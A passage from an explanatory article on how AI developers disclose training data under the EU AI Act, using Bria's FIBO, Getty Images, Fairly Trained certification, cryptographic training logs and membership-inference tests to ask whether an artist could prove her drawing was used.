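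Few companies have answered the criticism in detail. Blankvoort and colleagues cite replies that Google and OpenAI gave to the news site Euractiv in January 2026, when neither had published a summary. Both said they were still working to understand the requirements. They have since published summaries for several models. The lab also contacted the developers of the first summaries it graded. When the paper was written, only the Swiss team behind the language model Apertus had responded. The team, whose summary had the highest scores, accepted the lab's criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

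In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argued that well-funded AI companies should certainly be able to complete the form. This is a fair point about naming a crawler, which takes little effort. It is less conclusive about the list of domains, because a company that crawls the whole web has far more to sort through than a small project that relies on public datasets.

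The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had taken a very cooperative approach until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered respect for copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. She did not name the companies that received them.

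The Office has also opened a complaint tool and can order companies to correct their summaries. If it made Midjourney complete the form properly, Harrow would get the name of a crawler to block and a list of the largest sites it had copied from. She would still not find out whether her drawing was in the training data, because the form does not cover individual works.

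## Whether licensed data makes a fully licensed model

Bria earned the best grades in the AI Accountability Lab's table of image and video models, with summaries that list only licensed pictures. Bria has also disclosed which parts of its generator FIBO came from other companies, which makes FIBO a useful test of how much of a model such a claim covers.

### What Bria licensed

Bria reports in its summary of 2 August 2026 that it trained FIBO on 479 million images, all from data partners whose contracts expressly permit training generative models. This permission is much clearer than the one Adobe relies on, which is to develop "new features and services".

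Bria also names two frozen components. Alibaba made the autoencoder, Wan2.2-VAE, and has not published a summary of its training content. The AI company Hugging Face made the text encoder, SmolLM3-3B, and trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens of web, code, mathematics and reasoning data, about 93 times the amount of caption text Bria reports using for its own training. Bria "makes no representation" about where the training data for either component came from, and limits its licensing claims to the data it used to train the model itself.

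Bria's staff report further outside help in a technical paper, *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* (Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues, 2025). They say Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote the captions. When a user types a short prompt, another model first expands it into the long description that FIBO takes as input.

| Part of the system | Who trained it | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Image-generating network | Bria | 479 million licensed images |
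| Text encoder (SmolLM3-3B) | Hugging Face | 11.2 trillion tokens, including web text |
| Autoencoder (Wan2.2-VAE) | Alibaba | No published summary |
| Caption writer (Gemini 2.5) | Google | Data outside Bria's licences |
| Prompt expander | Google, or Alibaba with further training by Bria | Mostly data outside Bria's licences |

Some outside models influenced FIBO's weights without becoming part of FIBO. Early in training, Bria used a technique called REPA, which pushes a network's internal representation of an image towards that of an existing image-recognition model. Bria also added scores from two aesthetic predictors, one of them made by LAION, to the captions. A list of FIBO's frozen components leaves out these outside models.

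Bria's figures for the licensed pictures don't quite agree either. Gutflaish and colleagues give 120 million pictures with long captions, while the August summary says that fewer than 100 million of the 479 million pictures have long captions and the rest have shorter ones. Bria says on FIBO's model card that it selected the pictures from a dataset of about 1 billion. The company may have been counting pictures at different stages of training, but outsiders cannot tell.

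### Why Bria once answered "N/A"

In January, Bria (2026) entered "N/A" in the EU form's "model dependencies" field for an older generator, Bria 3.2. In August it disclosed that Bria 3.2 contains T5 version 1.1 XXL, a text encoder that Google trained on C4, a collection of text from Common Crawl's web archive. Bria also disclosed an open-source autoencoder but did not name it, although it promises in its new copyright policy to identify every such component.

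Bria's answer of "N/A" was probably correct, because the European Commission asks only whether the model is a modified version of a general-purpose model already on the EU market. Bria trained its own image-generating network and combined it with other companies' components, which is different from modifying someone else's generator. Bria describes the August disclosure as voluntary, and a competitor could lawfully omit the same facts.

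Bria's previous copyright policy, dated September 2025, is harder to defend because it said that "all of our models are trained only on fully licensed training data". The August 2026 version limits that claim to "the model weights Bria trains". Bria also used to say that its ban on web crawling "eliminates risks" from unlicensed content, but now says it substantially reduces them. Bria still makes stronger claims in its marketing. It advertises "100% licensed data" on FIBO's model card and promises "zero copyright infringement risks for commercial users" on the card for a later model, FIBO-Edit 1.5 Base.

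According to the new policy, Bria cannot check the components as it checks pictures, because its usual checks depend on warranties from licensors and open-source licences typically disclaim all warranties. Bria instead confirms that each component's licence allows commercial use. The licences give Bria permission to use Alibaba's and Hugging Face's software, but no assurance that those companies had permission from the people whose work they trained it on.

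Bria also published its summary late. Companies must publish one by the day a model goes on the EU market, and Bria dates FIBO's release to about 29 October 2025. Bria calls the August 2026 summary version 1.0, with no previous versions. Customers who adopted FIBO in its first nine months had to find the components in the technical paper or on the model card.

### How Getty Images repeats the claim

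Getty Images built its current generator on FIBO Lite, a variant with the same training content as FIBO. In its own summary, last updated in July 2026, Getty Images reports the same 479 million "fully licensed images" and answers "No" to the question about crawling. The company names FIBO Lite as a dependency and links to Bria's summary, but doesn't mention the text encoder or the autoencoder. A customer who reads only Getty's summary would not learn that part of the generator was trained on web text.

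Getty's answers may all be accurate, since the form asks about the data a company trained on, not the components it inherited. Getty also dated its summary slightly earlier than Bria's, so it may not have seen Bria's final wording. But Getty sells its generator with the promise that "web‑scraped" data has not polluted the training set, and many customers would assume this covers the whole product.

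Descriptions of a model's language support can leave out the encoder's role. Getty says it enriched its text training data to support prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. Bria says its long captions are in English and that the encoder's support for other languages affects which prompts the model can follow. Unless Getty added captions in those languages, the ability to understand a French prompt probably comes from Hugging Face's web-trained encoder.

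The European Commission's *General FAQ* asks companies in Getty's position to report only their own additions. Getty instead repeats Bria's total, so readers cannot tell what Getty added, if anything.

Two days after Bria disclosed the components, even the AI Accountability Lab's *FIBO* (2026) shortened the claim, praising "an excellent summary for a model trained entirely on licensed data".

### Captions written by another company's model

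Bria and Getty both answer "No" to the form's question about synthetic data, although Gemini generated FIBO's long captions. The Commission's question covers data that a company creates to train a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". It excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich existing data, and the Commission's example of this is adding text descriptions to images. Bria adds a note that it uses captions from third-party models, but Getty's summary has no such note.

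The exclusion makes some sense for artists, because captioning a licensed photograph doesn't add any other picture, such as Nina Harrow's harbour drawing, to the dataset.

The network learns from each picture and its caption together, so it picks up Gemini's way of connecting words with shapes, colours and lighting. Gutflaish and colleagues tested how much the captions matter by training a small model twice on the same pictures, once with short captions and once with long structured ones. The long captions improved the model's FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, from 34.04 to 19.01 (lower is better). Much of what made the licensed pictures useful therefore came from a model whose training data Bria had not licensed.

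### Whether a text encoder learns to draw

Bria could defend its text encoder by pointing out that SmolLM3-3B and T5 are language models trained only on text, so neither can contain Harrow's drawing. The encoder turns "harbour at dusk" into numbers, and the image-generating network is trained on licensed pictures to turn those numbers into an image.

This is a good answer to an illustrator, but not to a journalist whose articles are in C4. It also doesn't apply to every text encoder. In *Tech info/text encoder info*, an online discussion started by the user IlluminatiAI, a Bria employee says that the earlier Bria 2.3 used encoders based on CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures from the internet with their captions, so such an encoder has learned from other people's pictures even though it cannot generate them.

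A text encoder can also affect picture quality without having been trained to generate images. Gutflaish and colleagues trained a small generator with T5 and then with SmolLM3-3B, and the FID fell from 36.46 to 15.58. They also changed how the encoder connects to the generator, feeding in information from many of the encoder's layers instead of only the last. The experiment therefore shows that the text side of the system matters a great deal, but not whether the encoder's training text is the reason.

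Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and the company Radical Numerics tested that directly in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026). They used a score similar to FID, though its values can't be compared with FID values. In one experiment, they replaced a generator's T5-type encoder with a smaller one that took 13.5 times less computing to train, and the score worsened only from 63.3 to 66.7. In another, they trained two identical networks on the same pictures, one starting from random weights and the other from a language model trained on 36 trillion tokens. The first scored 46.6 and the second 47.8, so the earlier language training gave no advantage.

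These results support Bria's defence, but they make it harder to argue that a generator needs a web-trained encoder. The researchers trained a generator, Halcyon, from scratch on 100 million captioned pictures. A version with 1.6 billion weights scored 35.3 (lower is better), compared with 41.0 for a rival that used a ready-made language model. Bria has licensed almost five times as many pictures as Halcyon was trained on.

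However, Halcyon's pictures were only 256 pixels square, and FIBO has to follow descriptions of about 1,000 words, so the result may not carry over to FIBO. Halcyon also depended partly on the web, because the researchers used some web text to decide how to split words into tokens.

The defence fails for the autoencoder, which learns by compressing pictures and rebuilding them. It produces every pixel the user sees, though it does not determine what the picture shows. Chandrasegaran and colleagues replaced the equivalent part of another generator with one they trained on their own pictures, and the score improved from 147.0 to 63.3. Some of the improvement probably came from dividing each picture into four times as many pieces, but the total was still far larger than the change they got from swapping text encoders.

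Harrow's drawing could be among the pictures that Alibaba used, and Bria could not tell her whether it was. Bria's employee said in the online discussion that Bria 3.0 would have a new autoencoder trained on the company's own data, which would have avoided this problem, but Bria 3.2 and FIBO both use autoencoders trained by others. Halcyon's equivalent part rebuilt pictures more accurately than a ready-made alternative, which suggests that a company with 479 million licensed pictures could train its own.

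### When the uploader did not own the picture

The licensed pictures also have a weakness, because Bria's permission to use them depends on a chain of title, the series of agreements connecting the person who made a picture with the company that finally uses it. Bria requires its data partners to keep records of this chain and to warrant that the pictures are original, human-created and free of other people's rights. Image libraries that partner with Bria usually rely on similar promises from their contributors.

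Suppose someone copied Harrow's drawing from her portfolio site and uploaded it to a library, which then licensed it to Bria. The uploader had no rights to pass on, so neither the library nor Bria received any, however careful their contracts were. Bria could claim against the library for breach of warranty, and the library could claim against the uploader if it could find them. Harrow is not a party to these contracts, but she could sue Bria for copyright infringement, because good faith does not generally excuse copying. She might lose if a court found that training needed no permission.

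Even a low error rate would affect many people. If one in 10,000 of Bria's pictures came from someone without the rights, that would be about 47,900. Bria says it audits its partners and keeps a catalogue linking each picture to its origin, so it could probably trace a disputed file to the partner that supplied it. The catalogue could not prove that the partner's contributor had told the truth about holding the rights. Harrow would also have to suspect Bria before writing to its complaints address, and Bria's summary doesn't name any of the libraries she might search.

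### AI-generated pictures in stock libraries

Contributors can also upload AI-generated pictures. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on AI-generated pictures from Adobe Stock, including some made with Midjourney. Adobe put the share at about 5 per cent and said that every picture in the library, including those made with AI, went through moderation to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names.

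Moderation of this kind can keep a picture of a famous character out of the dataset, but it cannot remove what Midjourney learned from artists who had never licensed their work, because that influence may be spread through an ordinary-looking landscape. Firefly could therefore have learned indirectly from scraped art, even though Adobe had an agreement with every contributor. The 5 per cent figure covers only the early version of Firefly. Adobe still describes Firefly's training data as licensed pictures and works whose copyright has expired, a description that would also fit AI-generated stock.

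The EU form would not necessarily reveal pictures that a contributor made with Midjourney and sold through a library. Its synthetic data section covers material that the developer created or had others create on its behalf. The contributor is working for themselves, so the developer could arguably answer "No". It would then report the pictures as licensed data, for which it has to disclose only the type of content.

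Bria's contracts are stricter because they require human-created work. That should keep out pictures that contributors have labelled as AI-generated. But if a contributor hides how they made a picture, the library may pass on a false warranty without knowing it.

### Whether an indemnity covers a partner's model

Adobe's standard indemnity for Firefly pictures does not cover pictures made with partner companies' models in the same apps. Adobe sells separate cover for some of those models. A designer who switches from Firefly to a partner's model for one picture should check that the separate cover includes that model and that their employer has bought it.

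### What Fairly Trained certifies

An independent certificate could give customers better evidence than a developer's own description. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, a company can use four kinds of training data:

- works that someone with the necessary rights supplied under contract, expressly for training
- works under an open licence that suits the intended use
- works in the public domain worldwide
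- works that the developer fully owns

Fairly Trained said at its launch in January 2024 that models relying on fair use do not qualify for its certification. A company seeking certification must also check its suppliers' rights and record which data it used for each training run.

Fairly Trained counts a licence from a stock library as consent, even if the individual photographers never agreed to training. It acknowledges that creators disagree about this and does not claim to have settled the question. It aims to separate companies that license data from those that scrape it. The rule would therefore do little to help photographers who object to Adobe's contributor terms.

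Fairly Trained, a non-profit, decides whether to certify a company based on written answers about its data and internal processes. Its founder, Ed Newton-Rex, told Scientific American in early 2024 that "A lot of this is trust-based right now" and said his staff did not inspect developers' systems. He considered this adequate because companies that train without licences were fairly open about it. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year, which would not fund much inspection. Fairly Trained reviews certificates annually, expects companies to report changes that would disqualify them, and can withdraw a certificate if new information emerges.

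Fairly Trained's rules on components are stricter than the EU form. Any third-party or open model that a company uses, and any model that generates synthetic data for it, must meet the same data requirements. In August 2024, *Updating our individual model certification* gave companies the option of having only one part of a system certified, provided they tell users which parts are not. Its example was an image generator with a separate text encoder and autoencoder, although the first two companies to receive the new badge, Jen and Kits AI, make audio tools.

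FIBO as a whole would probably fail these rules, because Hugging Face trained FIBO's text encoder on web text that doesn't fit any of the four categories. Bria could apply for a certificate for the image-generating network alone, but the captions might be an obstacle because Fairly Trained's rule doesn't define synthetic data. If the term includes captions, Google would have to show that it had trained Gemini only on permitted data.

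Bria was among the first nine companies that the non-profit Fairly Trained certified, according to VentureBeat. If the certified models used the same kind of CLIP-based encoder as Bria 2.3, Fairly Trained either did not know about the encoder or did not apply its rule on third-party models to it. By December 2025, Bria no longer appeared on Fairly Trained's list of certified companies. The list includes no reason for this, and Jen and Kits AI are also missing from it, so Bria's absence does not show that it failed a review. The list includes KL3M, a language model, which suggests that a developer could find or build a text encoder that meets the standard.

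## Whether a training log can be proved complete

Fairly Trained certifies companies based on their written answers, and the judge who doubted that Meta had used only nine magazine issues had little to check Meta's list against. A training log would be better evidence in both cases if outsiders had reason to believe it was complete. A digital signature shows who issued the log and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the log is complete, because a developer can sign a log with half the pictures missing.

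Completeness matters most for exclusion claims, which are claims that a work was not in the training data. If Nina Harrow doesn't find her harbour drawing in a developer's log, the developer may still have trained on it without logging it.

### What a sealed log proves

An exact fingerprint of a file is also called a hash, and the rule for calculating it is a hash function. An append-only log chains hashes together by calculating each new hash from the previous one and the new entry. For example, if every picture has a number, the rule could be to multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new picture's number and keep the last two digits.

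| Entry | Picture's number | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

If the developer later deletes the second picture, the final code becomes 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, or 14. Anyone who wrote down 33 when the log was closed will notice. With two-digit codes, the developer could easily find other pictures that lead to 33. Real hash functions produce codes so long that finding two inputs with the same code should be infeasible.

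The final code is a simple commitment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint. The developer can give the code to a court or a collecting society without showing anyone the pictures. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) says that commitments are usually binding and also hiding, which means that the code reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash of a single picture does not hide it from someone who already has the file. Harrow could calculate the hash of her drawing and look for it in the log, unless the developer had mixed a secret random number into each entry.

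For a very large log, the developer can hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that a log of a billion pictures contains Harrow's drawing, the developer needs to supply only about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. If the developer sorts the fingerprints before building the tree, it can also prove that hers is missing by revealing the two neighbouring entries that hers would fall between.

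But if the developer in the example also trained on a fourth picture and never logged it, the final code would still be 33 and every check would still succeed. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a more detailed ledger, which records the documents used in each training step and a commitment to the model's weights after that step. The paper acknowledges that checking such a ledger shows that the record is intact, but not that the training happened as described. Proving the latter requires some link between the log and the model.

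### Retraining parts of the run

The most direct check is to repeat the whole training run and compare the results. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) rejects this as far too expensive. The results also wouldn't match exactly, because small hardware variations prevent any two runs from ending with identical weights.

Under one proposal, the developer gives a verifier a training transcript, which consists of the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The software calculates a random seed from the hashes of all the data and uses it to set both the starting weights and the order of the items. Changing a single bit of one item produces a completely different order, so a developer can't train on one dataset and afterwards invent another that fits the same saved weights.

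The verifier then tests the model for memorisation. Each item's score is the model's average error on unseen data minus its error on that item. The score rises sharply just after the model trains on the item, then gradually falls. The verifier can check whether the model was trained on the declared data by testing 1 per cent of the items in each part of the run. These tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computing used for the original training.

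In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, this test detected when as little as 5 per cent of the declared data was missing from part of the run. It could therefore help catch a company that exaggerates how much licensed data it used. It can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't have those items and so can't test the model's memory of them.

To find undeclared data, the verifier has to retrain part of the run and see whether the weights come out differently. This worked when Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent computer code to a segment of ordinary text. A smaller addition in a few segments would go undetected, and Harrow's drawing might be one picture in a billion. Choi and colleagues state that the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

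The verifier also has to see the developer's data, weights and code, which companies are unlikely to show a rival's lawyers. The experiments covered only language models, and Choi and colleagues thought image models trained for many epochs might need different memorization tests.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies this to model training. A developer that has committed to a dataset and a model can prove that it correctly trained the model on the dataset without revealing anything else about either.

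The developer's software rewrites each training step as a large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. It then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. If it does this for every step, from randomly chosen starting weights to the released model, the developer has no opportunity to train on a picture that isn't in the log. In principle, this is the best available evidence that a log is complete.

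The main obstacle is the time a proof takes. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning, takes two to four minutes for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though LoRA changes only a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four graphics processors.

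At these speeds, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about 5 to 69 hours to prove. A company that fine-tuned a generator on its own product photographs might accept that. A pre-training run of 500,000 steps would take three months to four years, and probably much longer, because pre-training changes all the weights. The developer could divide the work among many machines, but it would still have to pay for them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) is more optimistic, but its proposal relies on dedicated hardware.

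These proofs also don't keep the training procedure secret from the verifier, who has to know which procedure the developer claims to have followed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this procedure is often a trade secret.

Some proofs take less computation but prove less. Xia and colleagues describe one that shows only how well the finished model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close the model is to the best possible fit to the data. Adding one drawing to the training data would hardly change either result.

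Namazi and colleagues also avoid proving every training step. In their system, a trusted authority signs a description of an approved dataset, and the developer proves a mathematical relationship between that description and the change in the model's weights. Since nobody reruns or proves the training itself, it is hard to see how the proof would reveal that other pictures had contributed to the change.

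### Training on someone else's platform

Another approach is to have someone other than the developer run the training. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a prototype platform that trains models for its users and acts as a neutral observer. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the settings, but can't run its own code on the platform's machines. The platform hashes all the inputs and outputs and signs a bill of materials listing them.

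This approach addresses completeness by letting only the files the developer uploaded reach the model. A customer can hash the model they receive to check that it is the one the platform trained. Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

Customers have to trust whoever runs the platform and holds its signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform. An attacker who escaped the platform's restrictions could also undermine the records by tampering with the training.

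The harder problem for image generators is that the prototype supports only a few standard tasks, such as sorting pictures into categories, and excludes custom training code. A company like Bria, which combines other companies' components in its own way, would first need the platform's operators to approve and add its code. It would also have to move hundreds of millions of pictures onto someone else's computers.

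### How Training Witnesses records a run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that lets the developer keep the training on its own machines. Liu and Sharma published it in September 2026 to help machine learning researchers trust one another's results, and copyright was not their main concern. They assume that the developer may be dishonest and controls everything, including the training program and the data, except for a small sealed program that runs alongside the training and signs the log.

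The log records each update to the weights in this order:

1. Before the update, the software records a code for the current weights, hashes of the batch of data, and a code for the optimiser's state. The optimiser is the part of the software that decides how to change the weights, and its state typically includes running averages from earlier steps.
2. After the update, it records codes for the new weights and the new state.
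3. It calculates a random number from these records and a secret held by the sealed program. The number determines whether to check this update.
4. If it selects the update, the software repeats it with the declared batch. It compares the code for the weights and the full optimiser state, as well as one randomly chosen weight.
5. When the developer saves a version of the model for release, the software records a commitment to the whole file.

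The developer has to commit to the result of an update before it learns whether the software will check that update, so it can't be honest only about the updates that will be checked. The codes at the end of one update must also match those at the start of the next, and the released model must match an entry in the log. This prevents a developer from publishing a clean log for one model and releasing another.

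Recording all the weights at every update would be too slow, so Liu and Sharma use a much smaller summary that they call a sketch. They multiply each matrix of weights θ by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns, and hash the result, θQ. A sketch 1 per cent of the full size, for example, would reduce a row of 1,000 weights to 10 numbers.

Many different rows give the same 10-number sketch, but any two of them differ in at least 11 weights. This is because changes that leave the sketch the same must satisfy 10 independent equations, and if the developer alters 10 weights or fewer, the only solution is no change. A false update therefore either changes the sketch or alters at least 11 weights, which makes the check of a single random weight more likely to find it.

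Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. They added, removed and substituted training text, then checked 1 per cent of updates. They detected the changes with near certainty when the amount of altered text was enough to corrupt a model, according to earlier research. For the largest model, the method made training take at most 19 per cent longer and use at most 11 per cent more memory. A ten-day run would take up to about 12 days, a small increase compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof.

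### The chance of catching a false step

If the software checks each step independently with a probability of 1 per cent, and a check always exposes a false step, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99^k.

| False steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

The length of the run makes no difference. In a run of 500,000 steps, 459 is less than 0.1 per cent, so the method is very good at detecting systematic cheating, but it is much worse at protecting a single artist. If a developer secretly added Harrow's drawing to one batch in each of three epochs, it would have a 97 per cent chance of escaping detection.

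A developer could also reduce its risk of being caught by packing undeclared pictures into the same training steps. Evox alleges that companies trained on at least 100,000 of its car photographs. In batches of 2,000, that many pictures would fill only 50 steps, and random checks of 1 per cent of steps would miss all 50 about 60 per cent of the time. If the developer trained on the pictures three times, the chance of missing them all would fall to 22 per cent. Checking 10 per cent of steps would catch at least one false step more than 99 per cent of the time, even if the developer trained on the pictures only once, but the software would have to repeat ten times as much work.

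A failed check would show only that the declared batch did not produce the recorded result, so Evox still would not know whether the pictures were its own.

#### When a check might miss a false step

The arithmetic assumes that a check always exposes a false step. That is reasonable if the developer just trains on undeclared pictures, because this would normally also change the optimiser's state, which the software compares in full. But a more careful developer could run a step as declared and then alter only the weights, without changing the sketch. The check would then find the change only if it happened to pick one of the altered weights.

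Liu and Sharma's proof covers this case, but its guarantee is much weaker here. If the developer altered 11 of every 1,000 weights, a check would have a 1.1 per cent chance of finding the change. Since the software checks only 1 per cent of steps, the chance of catching each false step would be about 0.01 per cent. Even with 459 false steps, the chance of catching at least one would be only about 5 per cent. A change to a single row of weights would be even harder to find.

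It may be difficult to do anything useful with such a change. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million weights so that it responded differently to chosen texts while keeping the same sketch. Every altered version they report had a detectably different sketch. This is encouraging, but they tried one kind of attack on a small model, so the 99 per cent figure is not a guarantee against a determined cheat.

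### What Training Witnesses takes on trust

The sealed program is probably the weakest part of the method. It runs on the developer's own computers, and its secrets are protected mainly by obfuscation, which makes the code very hard to read or change. A company that extracted those secrets might be able to forge a log. Liu and Sharma had the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 spend eight hours trying to produce a false certificate, and it failed. They acknowledge that this was not a full professional security audit. A large company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit could put much more time and expertise into an attack. Cryptographic proofs that the code ran correctly could replace the sealed program, but they would be slower.

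The verifier also has to allow only one attempt per registered run and treat an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could keep restarting until the random checks missed its false steps.

What outsiders can check depends on what the developer releases. If it publishes the training data, the method and the weights, they can confirm that the data are what it declared. If it publishes only the weights, they can still check whether a particular item they have was kept out of training. The second check would suit Harrow, who has her own drawing and needs to check only that. For a generator that customers can use only online, such as Midjourney, Liu and Sharma list neither check as possible. A court could perhaps get around this by having an expert examine the weights in confidence.

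### Applying these methods to image generators

None of these studies tested its method on an image or video generator. Nothing obvious prevents Training Witnesses from working on one, since it applies to any self-contained update. The log could record the random seed for the noise added to each picture, so that the software could repeat the step exactly. But the largest published test used only two graphics processors, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on the much larger systems companies use.

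Pictures are also harder to look up than text. Training Witnesses hashes every run of words of a certain length, so a journalist could find one paragraph of an article inside a longer document. But if the developer had resized Harrow's drawing, Harrow could search even a complete log for the original's exact hash and find nothing.

Perceptual fingerprints would help, but the sealed program would have to calculate them itself, since a dishonest developer could supply false ones. But the program might never receive the pictures, because a developer can convert them all into compressed grids of numbers, called latents, before training. The log would then contain hashes of the latents, and to search it Harrow would have to crop, resize and compress her drawing in exactly the same way. A standard for picture logs would therefore need to cover this preparation as well as the training.

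The log also can't cover what happened before it began. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, beyond assuming that a verifier who inspects them would notice a large amount of hidden information. If a model starts from random numbers, a verifier can check that they are random. But a frozen component is already trained when the log begins. A complete log of FIBO's training could identify Alibaba's autoencoder by its hash, but Harrow would need a log from Alibaba to learn what it was trained on. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking such records into a full history to future work.

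### Why a complete log doesn't prove permission

Developers can include licences in these records. Akgül and colleagues commit to the licence for each data source alongside the data, and their system can prove that the training stayed within declared limits for each source. But the licence field contains whatever the developer entered. If a picture library had sold the developer a licence for a stolen copy of Harrow's drawing, the log could accurately record that purchase.

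*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for data in general. Cryptography can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report was correct. A library could sign the datasets it supplies, much as the authority does in Namazi and colleagues' system, and this would prevent a developer from inventing a supplier. That system assumes the authority is honest, but even an honest library can be wrong about who made a picture.

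A commitment can, however, show when a developer claimed to have permission. If a developer had lodged its log with a third party in 2025, it could not add a licence to the entry for Harrow's drawing after she sued in 2026. The court could compare what the developer recorded in 2025 with the contract.

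## What can be detected without the developer's records

If a developer keeps no sealed log or refuses to share one, Nina Harrow can still test the generator. She could try to make it reproduce her harbour drawing, or look for statistical signs that it was trained on the drawing. Anyone can type prompts into Midjourney, but some tests need the model's weights or its noise predictions, which companies with closed models don't release.

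### Making the model reproduce a picture

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data was public. They picked the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in the data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, or 175 million in total. Each image started from different random noise, so they should normally differ. When at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected memorisation and compared them with the training data. They confirmed 94 near-copies under a strict measure of pixel differences, and 109 in total after adding those they recognised by eye.

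The researchers extracted about one in 3,200 of the pictures most likely to be memorised. Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the data. The researchers also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures and extracted none, so this method would probably miss a drawing that the developer had downloaded once. Google's Imagen had memorised more, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated pictures and 3 of 500 unusual ones that each appeared only once in its data.

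Later the same year, Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, used far less computing to extract training pictures from systems including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Some outputs reproduced most of a training picture and changed the rest. Webster found these partial copies even in systems whose makers had removed duplicates from the training data.

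*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that extraction methods have usually relied on additional resources, such as the original captions or a searchable training set. Harrow doesn't need the training set because she can compare outputs with her own drawing, but she may not know what caption the developer used.

When extraction works, the evidence is strong. Nasr and colleagues picked out 50 memorised pictures from their 175 million images without a false alarm. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain that a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive work by chance. A harbour with the same boats in the same places would be hard to explain as coincidence, although a plain blue sky would prove little. Even a match like the harbour wouldn't show whether the developer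 took the drawing from Harrow's site or from someone else's repost.

### Testing a single picture

Membership inference tests for weaker traces. If the developer trained on Harrow's drawing, the model's error in predicting noise added to it should be slightly lower. The simplest test adds noise several times, averages the error and reports the drawing as used if the average falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold detects more used pictures but also produces more false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends judging a test by how much it detects at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, instead of by its average accuracy.

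*CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) applies four existing tests to eight image models trained on public collections. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only generated images. A language model writes slightly different versions of the picture's caption, the generator makes 10 images from each version, and the software measures how closely the best matches resemble the original. If the developer used the picture, the generator should still produce a similar image when the caption changes slightly.

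| Test | Models tested | Access needed | Used pictures detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Small models trained on tiny pictures | Weights, plus 16 comparison models | 71% | 1% |
| Best result in Dubiński and colleagues | Eight larger models | Noise predictions | 5.57% | 1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Four versions of Stable Diffusion | Generated images | 13.67% to 18.33% | 5% |

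The newest test is clearly better than random guessing at detecting used pictures, but too weak to support an accusation about one drawing. Guessing would detect the same share of used pictures as its false positive rate, whether that is 1 per cent or 5 per cent. Suppose a developer had trained on 100 of 1,000 pictures. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, the test would at best flag about 18 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 unused pictures, so more than two-thirds of the accusations would be false.

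Qi and colleagues also report good results on closed models, including DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o. They treated pictures from a LAION dataset as training data, and Flickr pictures released after 1 January 2025 as unused in training. OpenAI hasn't published a list of its training pictures, so it is an assumption that its two models were trained on the LAION pictures.

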